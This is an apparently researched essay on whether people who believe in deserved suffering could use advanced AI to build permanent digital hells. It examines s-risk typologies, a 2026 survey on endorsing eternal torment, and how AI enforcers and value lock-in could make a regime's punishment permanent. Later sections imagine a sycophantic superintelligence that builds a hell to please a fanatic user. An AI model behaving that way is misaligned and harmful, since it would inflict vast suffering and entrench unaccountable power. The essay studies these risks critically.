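# Retributive punishment as a suffering risk from AI value lock-in

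## What is the concern, and where does it come from?

The concern is that people who believe wrongdoers deserve extreme suffering could one day use advanced AI to inflict it on a vast scale and make it permanent. Past regimes that tortured their enemies were limited because victims died, jailers had to be paid, and dictators grew old or lost wars. AI could weaken all of these limits. The victims might be humans or minds that exist only on computers. Nobody has built anything like this, and the researchers who worry about it do so mainly because of how bad it would be.

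A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that "bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". David Althaus and Lukas Gloor proposed that wording in 2016, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that specialises in s-risks, uses it in its *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that their deserved suffering is good or just in itself. In Kant's classic example, the people of an island who decide to disband their society and scatter across the world must first execute the last murderer in their prison, even though no society would remain for the execution to protect. Most retributivists also hold that a punishment must not exceed what the wrong deserves.

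Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values controls the future and nobody can change those values. A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, such as a detailed emulation of a human brain or an AI that turned out to be conscious. Philosophers disagree about whether anything running on a computer could suffer, though some theories of consciousness allow it. A digital hell would be a virtual environment built to punish digital minds by making them suffer. In Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail*, some civilisations run such hells.

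### Suffering by accident and suffering on purpose

Most of the suffering that s-risk researchers worry about has nothing to do with punishment. Tobias Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018), written for the Center for Reducing Suffering and updated in 2022, sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about.

An incidental s-risk arises when suffering is a side effect of getting something else efficiently. Factory farming causes suffering this way, since miserable conditions are the cheapest way to meet the demand for meat. In the future, an AI might run huge numbers of simulated minds to learn about human psychology, without regard for their suffering. An agential s-risk arises when somebody with power causes suffering on purpose, as a sadist would. A natural s-risk needs no powerful agent. For example, wild animals might be starving and falling ill on a great many planets. Baumann notes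 that even factory farming does not qualify as an s-risk, because any s-risk would have to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude.

Baumann lists retributive punishment among the agential s-risks, alongside sadism, hatred and threats. On hatred, he argues that people readily divide the world into an ingroup and an outgroup, and that in extreme cases this leads them to want to harm the outgroup as much as possible. History has many massacres of people for their religion, ethnicity or politics, and he thinks similar dynamics could occur on an astronomical scale. He gives retribution only two sentences, describing it as seeking vengeance for real or perceived wrongs and citing past and present penal systems that have punished people with extraordinary cruelty.

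This is looser than the philosophical sense of the word. A retributivist judge can pass sentence calmly and with regret, without wanting revenge, and most retributivists would condemn the punishments Baumann has in mind as unjust. Cruel penal codes are also weak evidence about motive, because rulers used them for deterrence as well as retribution. So the typology establishes little more than that retribution is a possible source of deliberate suffering. Baumann calls his examples informed guesses. He deliberately kept them short because vivid scenarios tend to seem more representative than they are, a warning that applies fully to digital hells. He also allows that all his examples together might make up only a small part of the total risk.

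The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses retribution in more detail in its guide. It accepts that few humans want suffering for its own sake, but says many feel that people who break fundamental moral rules deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation would require. Hostility to an outgroup can amplify this feeling. Because such sentiments appear throughout history, the Center thinks they are unlikely to be a fluke and therefore fairly likely to persist unless people argue against them. The belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer has lasted, but public torture, once an ordinary part of justice in much of the world, has largely disappeared. The persistence of the belief is therefore not enough on its own to support the risk argument.

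### From cruel leaders to sincere fanatics

Research on agential s-risks first focused on personality. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) asked what would happen if someone like Hitler, Stalin or Mao controlled far more advanced technology. They define a malevolent person as someone with very high levels of at least some of the four traits psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive for one's own ends. Narcissism combines inflated self-importance with a craving for admiration. Psychopathy involves callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt, and sadism is pleasure in other people's pain. Mild forms of these traits are common, and many people flatter their boss or enjoy a political opponent's mishap. The essay is about extreme cases such as Hitler, who reportedly had the slow hangings of the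 men who plotted to kill him in 1944 filmed and watched the film repeatedly.

Althaus and Baumann argue that such people reach power more often than chance would suggest, partly because narcissists and Machiavellians strongly want power and partly because ruthlessness and deceit may help them win it. Those with good self-control are hard to spot because they avoid prison and have no reason to see a therapist. Many dictators have also passed themselves off as selfless servants of the people.

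The historical evidence that these leaders' personalities caused the harm is suggestive at best. Althaus and Baumann point out that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did terrible things, and that instability or extremist ideology might explain the atrocities better. But they also note that some autocrats, including Mikhail Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain, inherited repressive systems and used their power fairly well, which suggests that the individual leader makes some difference.

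Technology increases the harm a dangerous leader could do. A reckless leader might ignore warning signs while developing powerful AI, one who is quick to make threats could turn a dispute into a catastrophe, and a sadist could create suffering on an unprecedented scale. The worst case in the essay is a Stalin with an obedient AI and the ability to upload his mind to a computer. He would not die, and nobody would be left to restrain him. Althaus and Baumann also quote the philosopher William MacAskill, who argues that even an ideology that could not last forever on its own will do so if it is still in power when lock-in happens.

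The essay's list of ways in which malevolent leaders could cause s-risks covers recklessness, threats, sadism and permanent dictatorship, but not leaders who believe their victims deserve to be punished. Its main argument discusses ideology mainly as a rival explanation for past atrocities and as something that attracts people with dark traits. Althaus addressed retribution in a later short post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that most fanatical ideologies demonise their outgroup and demand excessive retribution, and that this is perhaps even more worrying than sadism, since a fanatic may count everyone outside the faith as a wrongdoer. He said he hoped to write more about it.

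The longer treatment, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by Althaus, Clare Harris and other co-authors, appeared between mid-January and late February 2026. It moves the focus from what powerful people are like to what they believe. It defines ideological fanaticism by three features: absolute certainty about both facts and morality, as in the Nazi doctrine that the Führer is always right; a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them"; and a readiness to use any means, including extreme violence.

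On this view, each mark is a matter of degree, and the greatest danger requires all of them together. A Nazi with doubts might change his mind, and hatred has no effect if no one is willing to act on it. Strong conviction alone does not qualify. Martin Luther King Jr. held radical views for his time, but he listened to evidence, built coalitions and rejected violence.

Each mark of fanaticism removes a safeguard on punishment. Certainty removes the doubt that makes a judge hesitate before an irreversible sentence. Dividing the world into good and evil makes more people count as guilty, in some ideologies everyone who disagrees. Someone who accepts any means sets no limit on how severe or how long a punishment can be. The result is fanatical retributivism, meaning retributive values without the usual limits on who deserves punishment, how severe it is and how long it lasts.

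A person can hold such values without being malevolent in the 2020 sense. Many fanatics act from sincere moral conviction and would die for their cause, which egoists rarely do, while the serial killer Ted Bundy had no significant ideology. According to the essay, many people with dark traits seem to know they have them and wish they were different, whereas fanatics seem more likely to examine their wish to cause suffering and stand by it. If so, giving fanatics more time to think would not reliably help. But this claim is a judgement, made in a footnote that cites no study.

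Althaus and his co-authors reject retributivism altogether because they consider it cruel and do not believe in the kind of free will that would let anyone deserve anything. Their argument about the risk does not depend on this. Retributivists who insist on limits have, if anything, an extra reason to fear people who drop them, because they consider undeserved or excessive punishment a grave injustice. Althaus and his co-authors also say they once found such scenarios "extremely far-fetched", but a survey they ran made them less sure.

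### One prisoner, four reasons

Retribution is easy to confuse with the other motives on Baumann's list. But if a state holds a prisoner in constant pain and can keep him alive indefinitely, what could end his suffering depends on the state's motive.

Suppose the state is indifferent to him. He works in a mine where the heat and dust torment him because the owners will not pay for ventilation. Nobody wants him to suffer, so once a machine can do the job more cheaply, the owners have no reason to keep him there.

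Now suppose that his captors hurt him as a threat, to make his brother, who commands a rebel army, surrender. Once the brother surrenders, they no longer have that reason to hurt the prisoner. If the brother refuses, they may continue for a while so that other people believe their next threat, but that reason also ends when there is nobody left to convince.

A sadistic warden inflicts pain for no further purpose, so he won't stop just because it serves none. But the pain depends on his enjoyment, and he might get bored or retire. He might also be just as happy with a convincing imitation of a suffering prisoner that feels nothing.

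A retributive judge may take no pleasure in punishment. She punishes the prisoner for what he did, so she has no reason to stop when the mine closes, the war ends or the warden leaves. Imitating his suffering would not satisfy her, because he would go unpunished. If she believes in proportionate punishment, his pain ends when he has served his sentence. But if she believes he deserves to suffer forever, only mercy, a change of mind or somebody stronger can end it.

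Althaus used a version of this contrast when a reader of the 2026 essay objected that wild animal suffering might continue far into the future and deserved more attention. He replied that people who love wilderness do not want the animals to suffer. They might accept a way to keep the ecosystem without the pain, either outright or in exchange for other things they value. Fanatics who think the suffering is morally required would refuse such an exchange.

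This is a large part of why the essay expects deliberate harm to matter more as technology improves. As disease and hunger recede, what powerful agents want for its own sake decides more of what happens. Factory farming fits that view poorly. By the Center on Long-Term Risk's figures, the number of land animals killed for meat rose from roughly 10 billion a year around 1970 to about 70 billion by 2020, and technology drove the growth without anyone wishing the animals harm. Indifference can therefore do enormous damage before anyone corrects it. A narrower claim still holds, which is that suffering someone wants for its own sake is harder to remove by invention or bargaining than suffering caused by indifference, however much of it there turns out to be.

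Real cases mix the motives. A dictator can punish rule-breakers both because he thinks they deserve it and because it displays his power, and a sadist can claim to be doing justice. The 2026 essay infers a retributive element in the Nazi camps, the Gulag and the Khmer Rouge's Tuol Sleng prison because the torture often seemed to go beyond what deterrence, interrogation or social control required. Sadism would also explain this excess, so the inference is weak for any particular prison. The point about what would make the suffering stop does not depend on that inference.

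### The argument in steps

Put as premises, the case runs as follows.

1. Some people hold retributive values without the usual limits: they think that many others deserve extreme suffering, and that it should last for a very long time or forever.
2. Some of these people could come to control powerful AI, whether as rulers, as a small group that seizes power, or as one faction among several. They would not need to rule everything. The 2026 essay reckons that fanatics with 1% of the accessible universe could still cause astronomical suffering.
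3. AI would make the punishment cheap and vast. The numbers are largest if digital minds can suffer, because whoever runs them can copy them.
4. Lock-in would stop later correction, so that the usual ends of a tyranny (death, revolt, defeat, second thoughts) would not arrive.

If all four premises are true, retributive punishment could become an s-risk. They must also be true of the same people. It is not enough for many survey respondents to want a hell if a quite different person ends up in charge of the AI. Without the fourth premise, the result might still be the worst atrocity in history, but people could end it.

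## Do people who believe in deserved suffering want it without limit?

Most philosophers who defend retribution do not want unlimited suffering. They think that what a person deserves both justifies punishment and limits its severity, a principle called proportionality. If a judge sentences a man to twenty years for stealing a bicycle, he does not deserve most of that sentence, and she wrongs him much as she would wrong an innocent man by imprisoning him. Nobody has found an exact way to match prison terms to crimes, and retributivists disagree about how to do it, but nearly any scale they might choose gives a finite punishment for a finite wrong.

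A proportional limit on suffering can still be very high. If Hitler deserved eighty years of agony for each of fifty million deaths, his punishment would have to end after four billion years. Many retributivists would object to far less, because they also think torture is wrong whatever the victim has done. But proportionality alone rules out only endless punishment, and it might allow a horrifying amount for the very worst criminals. The limit is much lower for everyone else, since few people have done anything that could earn even a year of agony.

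Christian theology has a well-known argument that eternal punishment is proportionate. It goes back to Anselm and Thomas Aquinas, and Jonathan Edwards, a preacher in eighteenth-century New England, stated it starkly. Its first premise is that the seriousness of a wrong depends partly on who is wronged, which is why kicking a man is worse than kicking a beetle. God is infinitely great, so a wrong against God is infinitely serious. Every sin is a wrong against God, so every sinner deserves infinite punishment. A finite creature can take in only so much pain at once, so the punishment has to last forever.

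The main reply is that how much punishment a wrong deserves depends on more than the victim's greatness. It also depends on the harm done, and nobody can harm an all-powerful God. The wrongdoer's understanding matters too, and no human being grasps what it would mean to offend someone infinite. The argument also makes a white lie and a massacre equally grave, because both are infinitely so, but proportionality requires ranking wrongs. Defenders can answer that God varies the intensity, so the liar suffers forever but mildly. The liar's total suffering is still infinite, which is hard to reconcile with any ordinary sense of what a lie deserves.

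Some defenders of eternal hell argue that the damned keep sinning there, so their sentence never ends. This replaces the older argument that sin against God is an infinite offence. A secular regime could use the same reasoning to add a year to a prisoner's sentence each time he cursed his torturers, although it would then be punishing him for reactions that the torture produced. The older argument also has a secular form, in which a fanatic puts the nation or the revolution in God's place and treats any disloyalty as infinitely serious.

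### Giving up retribution, or keeping it within limits

The philosopher Gregg Caruso rejects the whole idea of deserved suffering, including any limits it sets. *On Retributive Punishment* (Waters, 2024) summarizes the argument of his book *Rejecting Retributivism*. Caruso argues that people's actions and characters ultimately result from things they do not control, whether the laws of physics, chance or luck, so nobody is ever responsible in a way that would make them deserve to suffer. Daniel Dennett accepted that physics might fix the future, but argued that evolution has given humans the ability to foresee and avoid bad outcomes, including their own bad deeds, and that this is enough freedom for responsibility. Caruso replies that a mindless robot can also avoid obstacles, yet nobody blames it for what it does.

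Caruso and Dennett also argued about a pill that would instantly cure a criminal of any wish to offend. Caruso thought it would be wrong to punish him after he had taken it, because the punishment would achieve nothing. Dennett thought punishment would still be necessary. Waters prefers a middle position, accepting the wish that a wrongdoer feel shame at what he did but not the wish that he feel pain whether or not he understands anything. If Hitler was incapable of moral insight, Waters writes, torturing him would be no better than torturing a rabid dog. Punishment meant to bring about shame has a natural stopping point, unlike a sentence of endless pain.

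In *The Dogma of Opposing Welfare and Retribution*, Dahan Katz (2023) argues that people who care about human welfare don't have to give up retribution. In her view, both can rest on the equal worth of persons, which is a reason to protect people before anyone wrongs them and to hold the wrongdoer to account afterwards. A retributivist can therefore support schools, health care and crime prevention as much as anyone. She also denies that retributivists must accept cruel prisons. They defend punishment "only on the deserving and only to the extent of their desert", and they can object to exploitation or discrimination on other grounds even when a sentence fits the crime.

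Dahan Katz's critics blame retributive thinking for mass imprisonment in the United States. She replies that American sentencing law depends more on how dangerous an offender is than on what he deserves, while German law ties punishment more closely to culpability and is much milder. Two countries are a small sample, and she says that evidence on such causes is hard to get. But the comparison makes it difficult to treat harsh punishment as the natural result of believing in desert.

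Dahan Katz also maintains that retributive views generally do not treat suffering as good in itself. Someone who wants wrongdoers held to account might be satisfied with a trial, public blame and a loss of liberty, whereas someone who builds a digital hell must want them to suffer. Under Caruso's argument, the builder would have no justification for putting anyone there, and under Dahan Katz's, there would be none for almost anyone. The two disagree about ordinary criminal justice, but neither argument supports unlimited punishment.

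### What ordinary people want when they punish

Most people have never read this literature, and they could easily believe in deserved suffering without the limits philosophers place on it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al.) cites psychology papers by Carlsmith (2006) and by Goodwin and Gromet (2014) for the claim that most people's intuitions about punishment are at least partly retributive. The paper adds that most people seem to want to punish only a fairly small set of serious wrongdoers, and do not seem to want the suffering to be extreme or permanent.

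*Exploring free will beliefs and attitudes towards punishment* (2026) found that British, Norwegian and Swedish participants who believed more strongly in free will preferred harsher sentences. Caruso would expect this, although wanting to punish may also make it easier to believe in free will. *How Belief In Pure Evil Relates to Perceptions and Punishment* (Webster, 2026) found that, among 197 students, those who believed more strongly in pure evil wanted a mass shooter punished more, apparently because they dehumanised him more and cared more about retribution. The study was small, but its results fit the worry about ideologies that divide humanity into good and evil.

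People can also feel this impulse without endorsing it. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy in which Hitler, paralysed and blinded, lies in such pain that "every moment feels like an infinity". Sapolsky insists that he would never want to act on it. A survey about hell could easily include many people who feel the same impulse without endorsing it.

### The 2026 survey

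Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and kept 1,084 of them, about 35%. Participants had to pass two attention checks, report that they had answered with complete honesty and give a plausible age. One question asked what share of humanity deserves an extremely happy life, and a later one asked what share deserves unbearable pain forever. The team also dropped anyone whose answers to these two questions added up to more than 110%, because such answers contradict each other.

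Three statements measured support for extreme punishment, each rated on a seven-point scale where five or more counted as agreement. The "create hell" statement was that if hell did not exist, or no longer existed, people should create it "to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". The "would create system" statement was that the respondent would, if able, create "a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever". The "want system" statement was that the world should have such a system.

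People can easily agree with statements like these without meaning much by them. The words "evil" and "deserving" encourage agreement, and someone might agree while thinking that few people, or none, fit the description. So the team asked two more questions. The first was how long "the most evil or extremely immoral people" should be made to feel extreme, unbearable pain, with eleven options from "Not at all" through minutes and hours to "Millions of years" and finally "Forever". The second was "Of all the people in the world, what proportion deserve unbearable pain forever?", with a slider from 0% to 100%. The team called people "consistent and concerning" if they agreed with a statement, chose "Forever" and put the slider at 1% or more.

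| Statement | All three answers: US, UK, Pakistan | All three answers: China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey | Agreement alone: US, UK | Agreement alone: the other four countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% | 18–20% | 51–57% |
| Want system | 8–11% | 19–24% | 13–18% | 39–53% |
| Would create system | 7–11% | 16–23% | 15% | 35–52% |

More than half of the participants thought that at least 1% of humanity (roughly 80 million people) deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter put the figure at 7% or higher. Far fewer met the combined measure. Many people seem to think that somebody deserves eternal agony without wanting anyone to create a means of inflicting it. They may leave the matter to God, or think that other considerations outweigh the reason to punish people who deserve it.

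If the slider moved in whole percentage points, a person thinking of a few hundred of history's worst tyrants could choose only between 0%, which would seem to spare them all, and 1%, which condemns 80 million people. Some of those who answered 1% may therefore have meant far fewer people, but this cannot explain the answers of the quarter who chose 7% or more.

Combining the questions cuts apparent support in Pakistan by about four-fifths. In that sample, 51% agreed that we should create hell, but only 25% also chose "Forever", and only 10.5% met both conditions and said that at least 1% of people deserve it. More than half of those who wanted a hell with endless pain therefore put the share of people who deserve it below 1%. Some of them may have wanted hell as a deterrent and hoped it would stay empty. Others were probably not reading closely, since only 13% of the Pakistani participants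 had passed the filters. If Pakistan supplied a sixth of the original sample, about 67 people remained after filtering, so the 10.5% represents about seven people.

Althaus et al. also compared answers to the "create hell" statement with other traits. Agreement correlated at 0.25 with a sadism scale, chosen because none of its items mention people deserving to suffer, and at 0.26 to 0.37 with several items on fanaticism. The strongest link was with the view that society should always adhere to the respondent's core principles "regardless of whether people agree with them". These correlations are modest. At 0.25, people's rankings on the two measures share only about 6% of their variation, so there must be many supporters of hell who are not especially sadistic. The positive link with sadism is at least consistent with *When empathy leads to aggression* (Camara et al., 2025), which found that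 people with more callous and unemotional traits cared less about victims and leaned more towards harsh punishment.

### Careless answers and habits of answering

Online surveys always collect some junk responses, but even a sample made up entirely of random clickers would fall far below the 11% to 25% in the results. Three of the seven points on the scale count as agreement, one of the eleven durations is "Forever", and 100 of the slider's 101 whole-number positions are at 1% or above. A person who clicked at random would meet the combined measure for "create hell" with a probability of 3/7 × 1/11 × 100/101, or about 3.9%. This rough calculation does not come from the survey team.

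Response habits are a harder problem. Some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, and some tend to pick the last option in a list. Agreement was the alarming answer to all three statements, "Forever" was the last option, and almost any movement of the slider was enough, so someone with both habits would meet the measure nearly every time. Multiplying the probabilities doesn't solve this, because answers produced by the same habit aren't independent. If one participant in ten answered this way, they would account for most of the American result. If such habits are more common in some countries than in others, they could also create differences between countries that have nothing to do with hell.

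The same habit would inflate the correlations with fanaticism, since agreement was the fanatical answer on those items too. The team reports that almost all of the items correlated about as strongly with the other questions on eternal punishment. Either a real link between fanaticism and cruelty or a general tendency to say yes would produce that pattern. Including reverse-worded statements, such as "nobody should ever suffer forever", and showing the durations in a random order would each help to distinguish the two explanations.

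OscarD's forum post *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* compares futures led by China and by the United States. In the comments, Wei Dai, who has long written about AI risk, suggested in October 2025 that belief in eternal punishment counted against a future led by the West. Althaus replied in February 2026 with the survey, in which 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed such statements, compared with 10–14% of Americans. He wrote that if that result held up, the concern would count against a future dominated by China.

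Wei Dai then found in the supplementary tables that a quarter of the Chinese participants apparently thought at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal unbearable pain. He called this so crazy that there had to be another explanation, such as inattention. Althaus replied that the table covered nearly everyone, including people who had failed the checks. After filtering, a quarter of the remaining Chinese participants put the figure at 10% or more. Wei Dai accepted the correction but argued that if the Chinese participants had been so much less careful to begin with, the answers left after filtering were probably noisier too.

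Clare Harris, who analysed the data, answered that the team had designed the combined measure so that people clicking at random would rarely meet it. The share who met it also stayed about the same when she removed all filtering and included everyone who had reached the questions. She could not model carelessness from response times, as Wei Dai had proposed, because the survey had not recorded them for individual questions. She did not accept the assumptions that other ways of modelling it would require.

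Harris's reply deals with random clicking, but her robustness result doesn't rule out other kinds of careless answering. The filters removed almost two thirds of the participants. If those people had been clicking at random, putting them back should have pulled the share down towards 4%. It hardly moved, so most of them weren't clicking at random. They may have answered the hell questions sincerely and failed a check elsewhere, but careless people who agree with everything and pick the last option would also have kept the share up. A stricter sample of 748 people is better evidence, because the team also required fluency in the survey's language and written answers that showed serious engagement. That sample gave similar, though somewhat less retributive, results.

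The comparison between countries is weaker still. The American and British participants were recruited through Prolific and those in the other four countries through Positly, so some of the gap may reflect the platforms. In the United States, where the team used both, 39% of Prolific participants were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% on Positly. The Positly figure is much closer to what representative surveys find. Religion doesn't explain the pattern in any simple way either, since China, where most people are atheist or agnostic, was in the higher group.

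Althaus and his co-authors acknowledge most of these problems. Their samples do not represent national populations, and meanings may have shifted in translation despite the use of professional translators. Answers to abstract hypotheticals are notoriously unreliable, and participants in a hurry may have simply expressed strong dislike of evil people instead of considering the question. The researchers hope that few respondents would act on their answers. But they note that a powerful AI could make acting on a preference about as easy as ticking a box, in which case a careless answer would be more harmful than it is now.

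The survey is good evidence that more than a handful of people in each of the six countries will consistently endorse eternal torture when a questionnaire offers it, but it is poor evidence for any particular percentage. OscarD suggested having an AI interview the people who consistently endorsed it and gently argue for less suffering, to see how firmly they held the view. That would probably teach researchers more than a larger sample would.

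### Would people want to punish an AI?

The survey covered only the punishment of people, but an AI could also become a target if the public blamed it for some harm. In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) reviewed existing research from psychology, law and computing to find out whether people who blame an AI also want it punished, and what punishment would satisfy them. They found very few studies that had directly measured the desire to punish an AI.

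Lima and colleagues found that participants held AI systems moderately responsible for harm and explicitly wanted to punish them, but doubted that punishment would succeed as retribution or deterrence. They thought it could only reform the system, much as corrective feedback does. Most were also unwilling to grant an AI money or independence, which would leave a court with little to take away.

People can be more vindictive in the moment than on reflection. In an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra, a computer program divided a pot of money unfairly, and participants gave up some of their own share so that the program would get less. Afterwards they recognised that money meant nothing to it. Ungless and colleagues take this as a hint that people may want an AI to suffer even when they say they only want it reformed. A money game is weak evidence for that, because participants may simply have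 treated the program by the rules they use with other people.

Ungless and colleagues argue that the desire to punish an AI depends on how it seems to people, regardless of what it is really like. If they are right, the public could want to punish a system that feels nothing, and no suffering would follow. The danger would arise if the AI could suffer. Lima's participants doubted that retribution could work on a machine, but people who became convinced that machines feel pain might lose that doubt. Others would presumably become more merciful. Nobody yet knows which reaction would be more common, or how much punishment would satisfy someone an AI had badly harmed.

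## How could AI carry out such punishment and make it permanent?

People who want a hell have never had the means to build one. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes several ways advanced AI might make one possible. These differ mainly in who wants the punishment and why, and all require AI far more powerful than any in use today.

### Routes to a hell

The simplest way to carry out such punishment is with an intent-aligned AI, one that tries to do what its user or controller wants. A ruler who thinks heretics deserve endless pain might gain control of such a system. Some human police leak information, hesitate or take bribes, and a human army can turn on the ruler. If AI systems do the arresting and guarding, there are no people in those jobs who could refuse. The ruler might already hold office, or a small group might seize power with AI's help. Althaus and his co-authors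 note that most fanatics who came to rule did so through violent coups or revolutions, as Lenin and Mao did, and that Hitler tried a coup in 1923 before he turned to elections. They think fanatics may be only somewhat more likely than other people to attempt an AI-enabled coup, and they worry more about what a fanatic would do after winning.

Althaus and his co-authors worry more about religious fanatics than secular ones. They fear a fanatic who misreads his own religion or uses it to excuse his existing sadism. They know of no serious theologian who has ever advocated building a hell. Christianity and Islam both reserve final judgment for God, so most believers would call a man-made hell blasphemy. Many Christians also reject eternal torment. Universalists believe God will eventually save everyone, and annihilationists believe the unsaved cease to exist. The hells of Hinduism and Buddhism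 are temporary.

Some passages in scripture and theology describe hell as a real place where much of humanity will suffer without end. A fanatic who takes them literally might decide he has a duty to create such a hell if it does not already exist. People have tried to fulfil prophecies before. ISIS wasted resources on the unimportant Syrian town of Dabiq because of a prophecy that a final battle would take place there. Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently wanted in part to make predictions in the Torah come true.

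These precedents are only partly relevant, because believers can take part in a prophesied battle, whereas scripture leaves hell to God. A believer who is sure that hell exists also has no need to build one, since he thinks the wicked will end up there anyway. The person most likely to build one is probably someone who has begun to suspect that hell doesn't exist but still thinks it should.

An AI might also create a hell that nobody asked for. Some chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they tell users what they want to hear. Althaus and his co-authors imagine a superintelligent AI with the same tendency serving a religious fanatic. It might rebuild the world to fit his beliefs, giving him the paradise he expects and presenting itself as God. Thomas Aquinas wrote that the blessed in heaven can see the sufferings of the damned, so if the user expected to see them too, the AI might create a hell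 for him to watch.

But an AI willing to impersonate God would presumably fake the damned too, since convincing figures that feel nothing would please the user just as much. Real suffering would follow only if the AI tried to make his beliefs true, rather than just make him feel that they were.

A secular regime could sentence "traitors" or "counter-revolutionaries" to endless pain for political reasons, and could define those crimes very broadly. In a toast in 1937, Stalin promised to destroy anyone who threatened the unity of the state by their actions or even their thoughts, along with their family. But his police tortured hundreds of thousands of people into false confessions and then executed them, which ended their suffering. A regime with no doctrine of hell would need another reason to keep its enemies alive and in pain.

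Competition within a movement could push it toward harsher punishment. In a purity spiral, members prove their loyalty by taking ever more extreme positions, as happened in the French Revolution's Reign of Terror and in Mao's Cultural Revolution. Once some members call for eternal torture, anyone who proposes only execution looks weak, and perhaps like a traitor. The definition of an enemy also widens, so the movement always has someone to punish, even after it has won.

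Althaus and his co-authors call this far-fetched, and it is also hard to reconcile with permanent punishment. The Terror ended when Robespierre's frightened colleagues turned on him. A ruler with AI enforcers would not depend on his colleagues, so he could end the contest whenever he liked. But he might wait until the movement's values were at their cruellest, and then make them permanent.

### What the technology would change

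A medieval torturer could punish only one victim at a time, for the hours or days before the victim died. A prison camp can hold many more people, but each needs food, space and guards. Using AI as guards would lower the cost of each extra prisoner. Medicine that stopped ageing could keep a human prisoner alive for centuries, and a digital mind could run for as long as somebody maintained the hardware.

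Technology also makes it easier to do harm without facing the victims. Althaus and his co-authors point out that the crew of the Enola Gay, who dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, probably could not have killed the city's people by hand. A ruler who gave his orders to an AI would not need people to carry them out.

One might object that such a powerful ruler would have no reason to punish anybody. Suppose the police catch one thief in ten, and the government thinks an expected penalty of one year in prison is enough to deter theft. It then has to sentence each thief it catches to ten years. If surveillance catches every thief, one year is enough, and if AI can prevent theft altogether, no sentence is needed.

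This is a good argument against using cruelty as a deterrent, and it might persuade people who want a hell only as a warning. It does not weaken the retributive motive, because preventing every future crime still leaves past crimes unpunished.

The following example shows what the number of possible victims depends on. Each numbered point is an assumption, and nobody has measured any of the quantities.

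1. The resources that civilisation eventually controls could run 10²⁰ digital minds at once.
2. A fanatical bloc holds 1% of those resources.
3. The bloc spends 1% of its share on punishment.
4. A mind in torment costs as much to run as any other mind.
5. Digital minds can suffer.

The bloc would then use one ten-thousandth of the total to punish 10¹⁶ victims, about 85,000 times the number of humans ever born (roughly 117 billion).

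The number of victims depends almost entirely on the first assumption, how many minds the resources could support. If the bloc were a tenth the size and spent a tenth as much of its share on punishment, there would still be 10¹⁴ victims, or about 850 times the number of people ever born. But if the same resources could support only ten billion minds, a little more than today's human population, the original percentages would give one million victims, a terrible crime, but no larger than some in history.

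The fifth assumption is that something running on a computer can feel. If this is false, a digital hell contains no suffering, however cruel its builders are. A regime that wrongly believed its digital prisoners were in pain might punish them instead of living people. Otherwise, the danger would be to human prisoners, and their number would depend on how many people the bloc could keep alive.

The figure of 10¹⁶ also fits the retributive motive badly. A retributivist wants to punish the guilty, and far fewer than 10¹⁶ people have ever lived. To reach that number, the bloc would have to make about 85,000 copies of every human who ever lived, or create new minds and condemn them. Someone who wants people to get what they deserve has no obvious reason to do either, although a sadist might.

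Long sentences fit the retributive motive better. Suppose a regime captured 80 million people, or 1% of humanity, and kept them in agony for a million years. They would suffer for a total of 8 × 10¹³ years. That is about 20 times as long as all human life so far, which adds up to about 4 × 10¹² years if the 117 billion humans ever born lived for 35 years on average. Retribution could therefore cause suffering on this scale without copying anyone, provided nobody stopped it for a million years.

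### How it could last

No government has ever lasted anywhere near that long. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) lists four things that have brought governments down or changed their values: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology that favours new values, and rebellion. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could remove all four.

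The clearest way AI could make such punishment permanent is by preventing rebellion. A regime whose soldiers and police are loyal AI systems would not face a mutiny from them, and it could watch everyone else. Even without AI, the worst regimes have rarely fallen to protest. Althaus and his co-authors point out that Stalin and Mao ruled until they died and that foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that a future dictator could design his subjects to approve of him. Surveillance might then become unnecessary.

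MacAskill's essay also describes the uploaded Stalin whom Althaus and Baumann feared, and has him fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But escaping death may not keep a ruler in power much longer. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg which suggests that, without ageing, the average dictator would have ruled for only four more years. The economist Bryan Caplan, however, thinks that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Both could be right if most dictators lose power to rivals before age ends their rule. Ending death would then matter most for a ruler whose AI enforcers had already removed those rivals.

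The enforcers would also have to keep the same values. Forethought describes how a dominant power could use AI to fix a constitution, and the same method would work for a penal code. The power would train an AI to understand the rules and to have enforcing them as its goal. It would put that AI in charge of the police and military machines, and store copies in many places so that no accident could destroy them all. From time to time, it would run an untouched copy of the original AI to check what the rules meant and whether the working systems had drifted.

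*AGI and Lock-in* adds that keeping many copies of the stored data can solve the problem of random damage, because the chance that most of the copies are corrupted falls exponentially as their number grows. It is harder to prevent an AI's goals from changing, because the AI has to learn new things to do its job, and some of what it learns might alter those goals. The regime could have many copies of the AI with slightly different experiences vote on each decision, or it could keep its AIs away from any argument that might cause doubt, if necessary by stopping philosophy altogether. Forethought suggests that people may also one day be able to protect their beliefs by editing their own minds so that no evidence could ever shake their faith.

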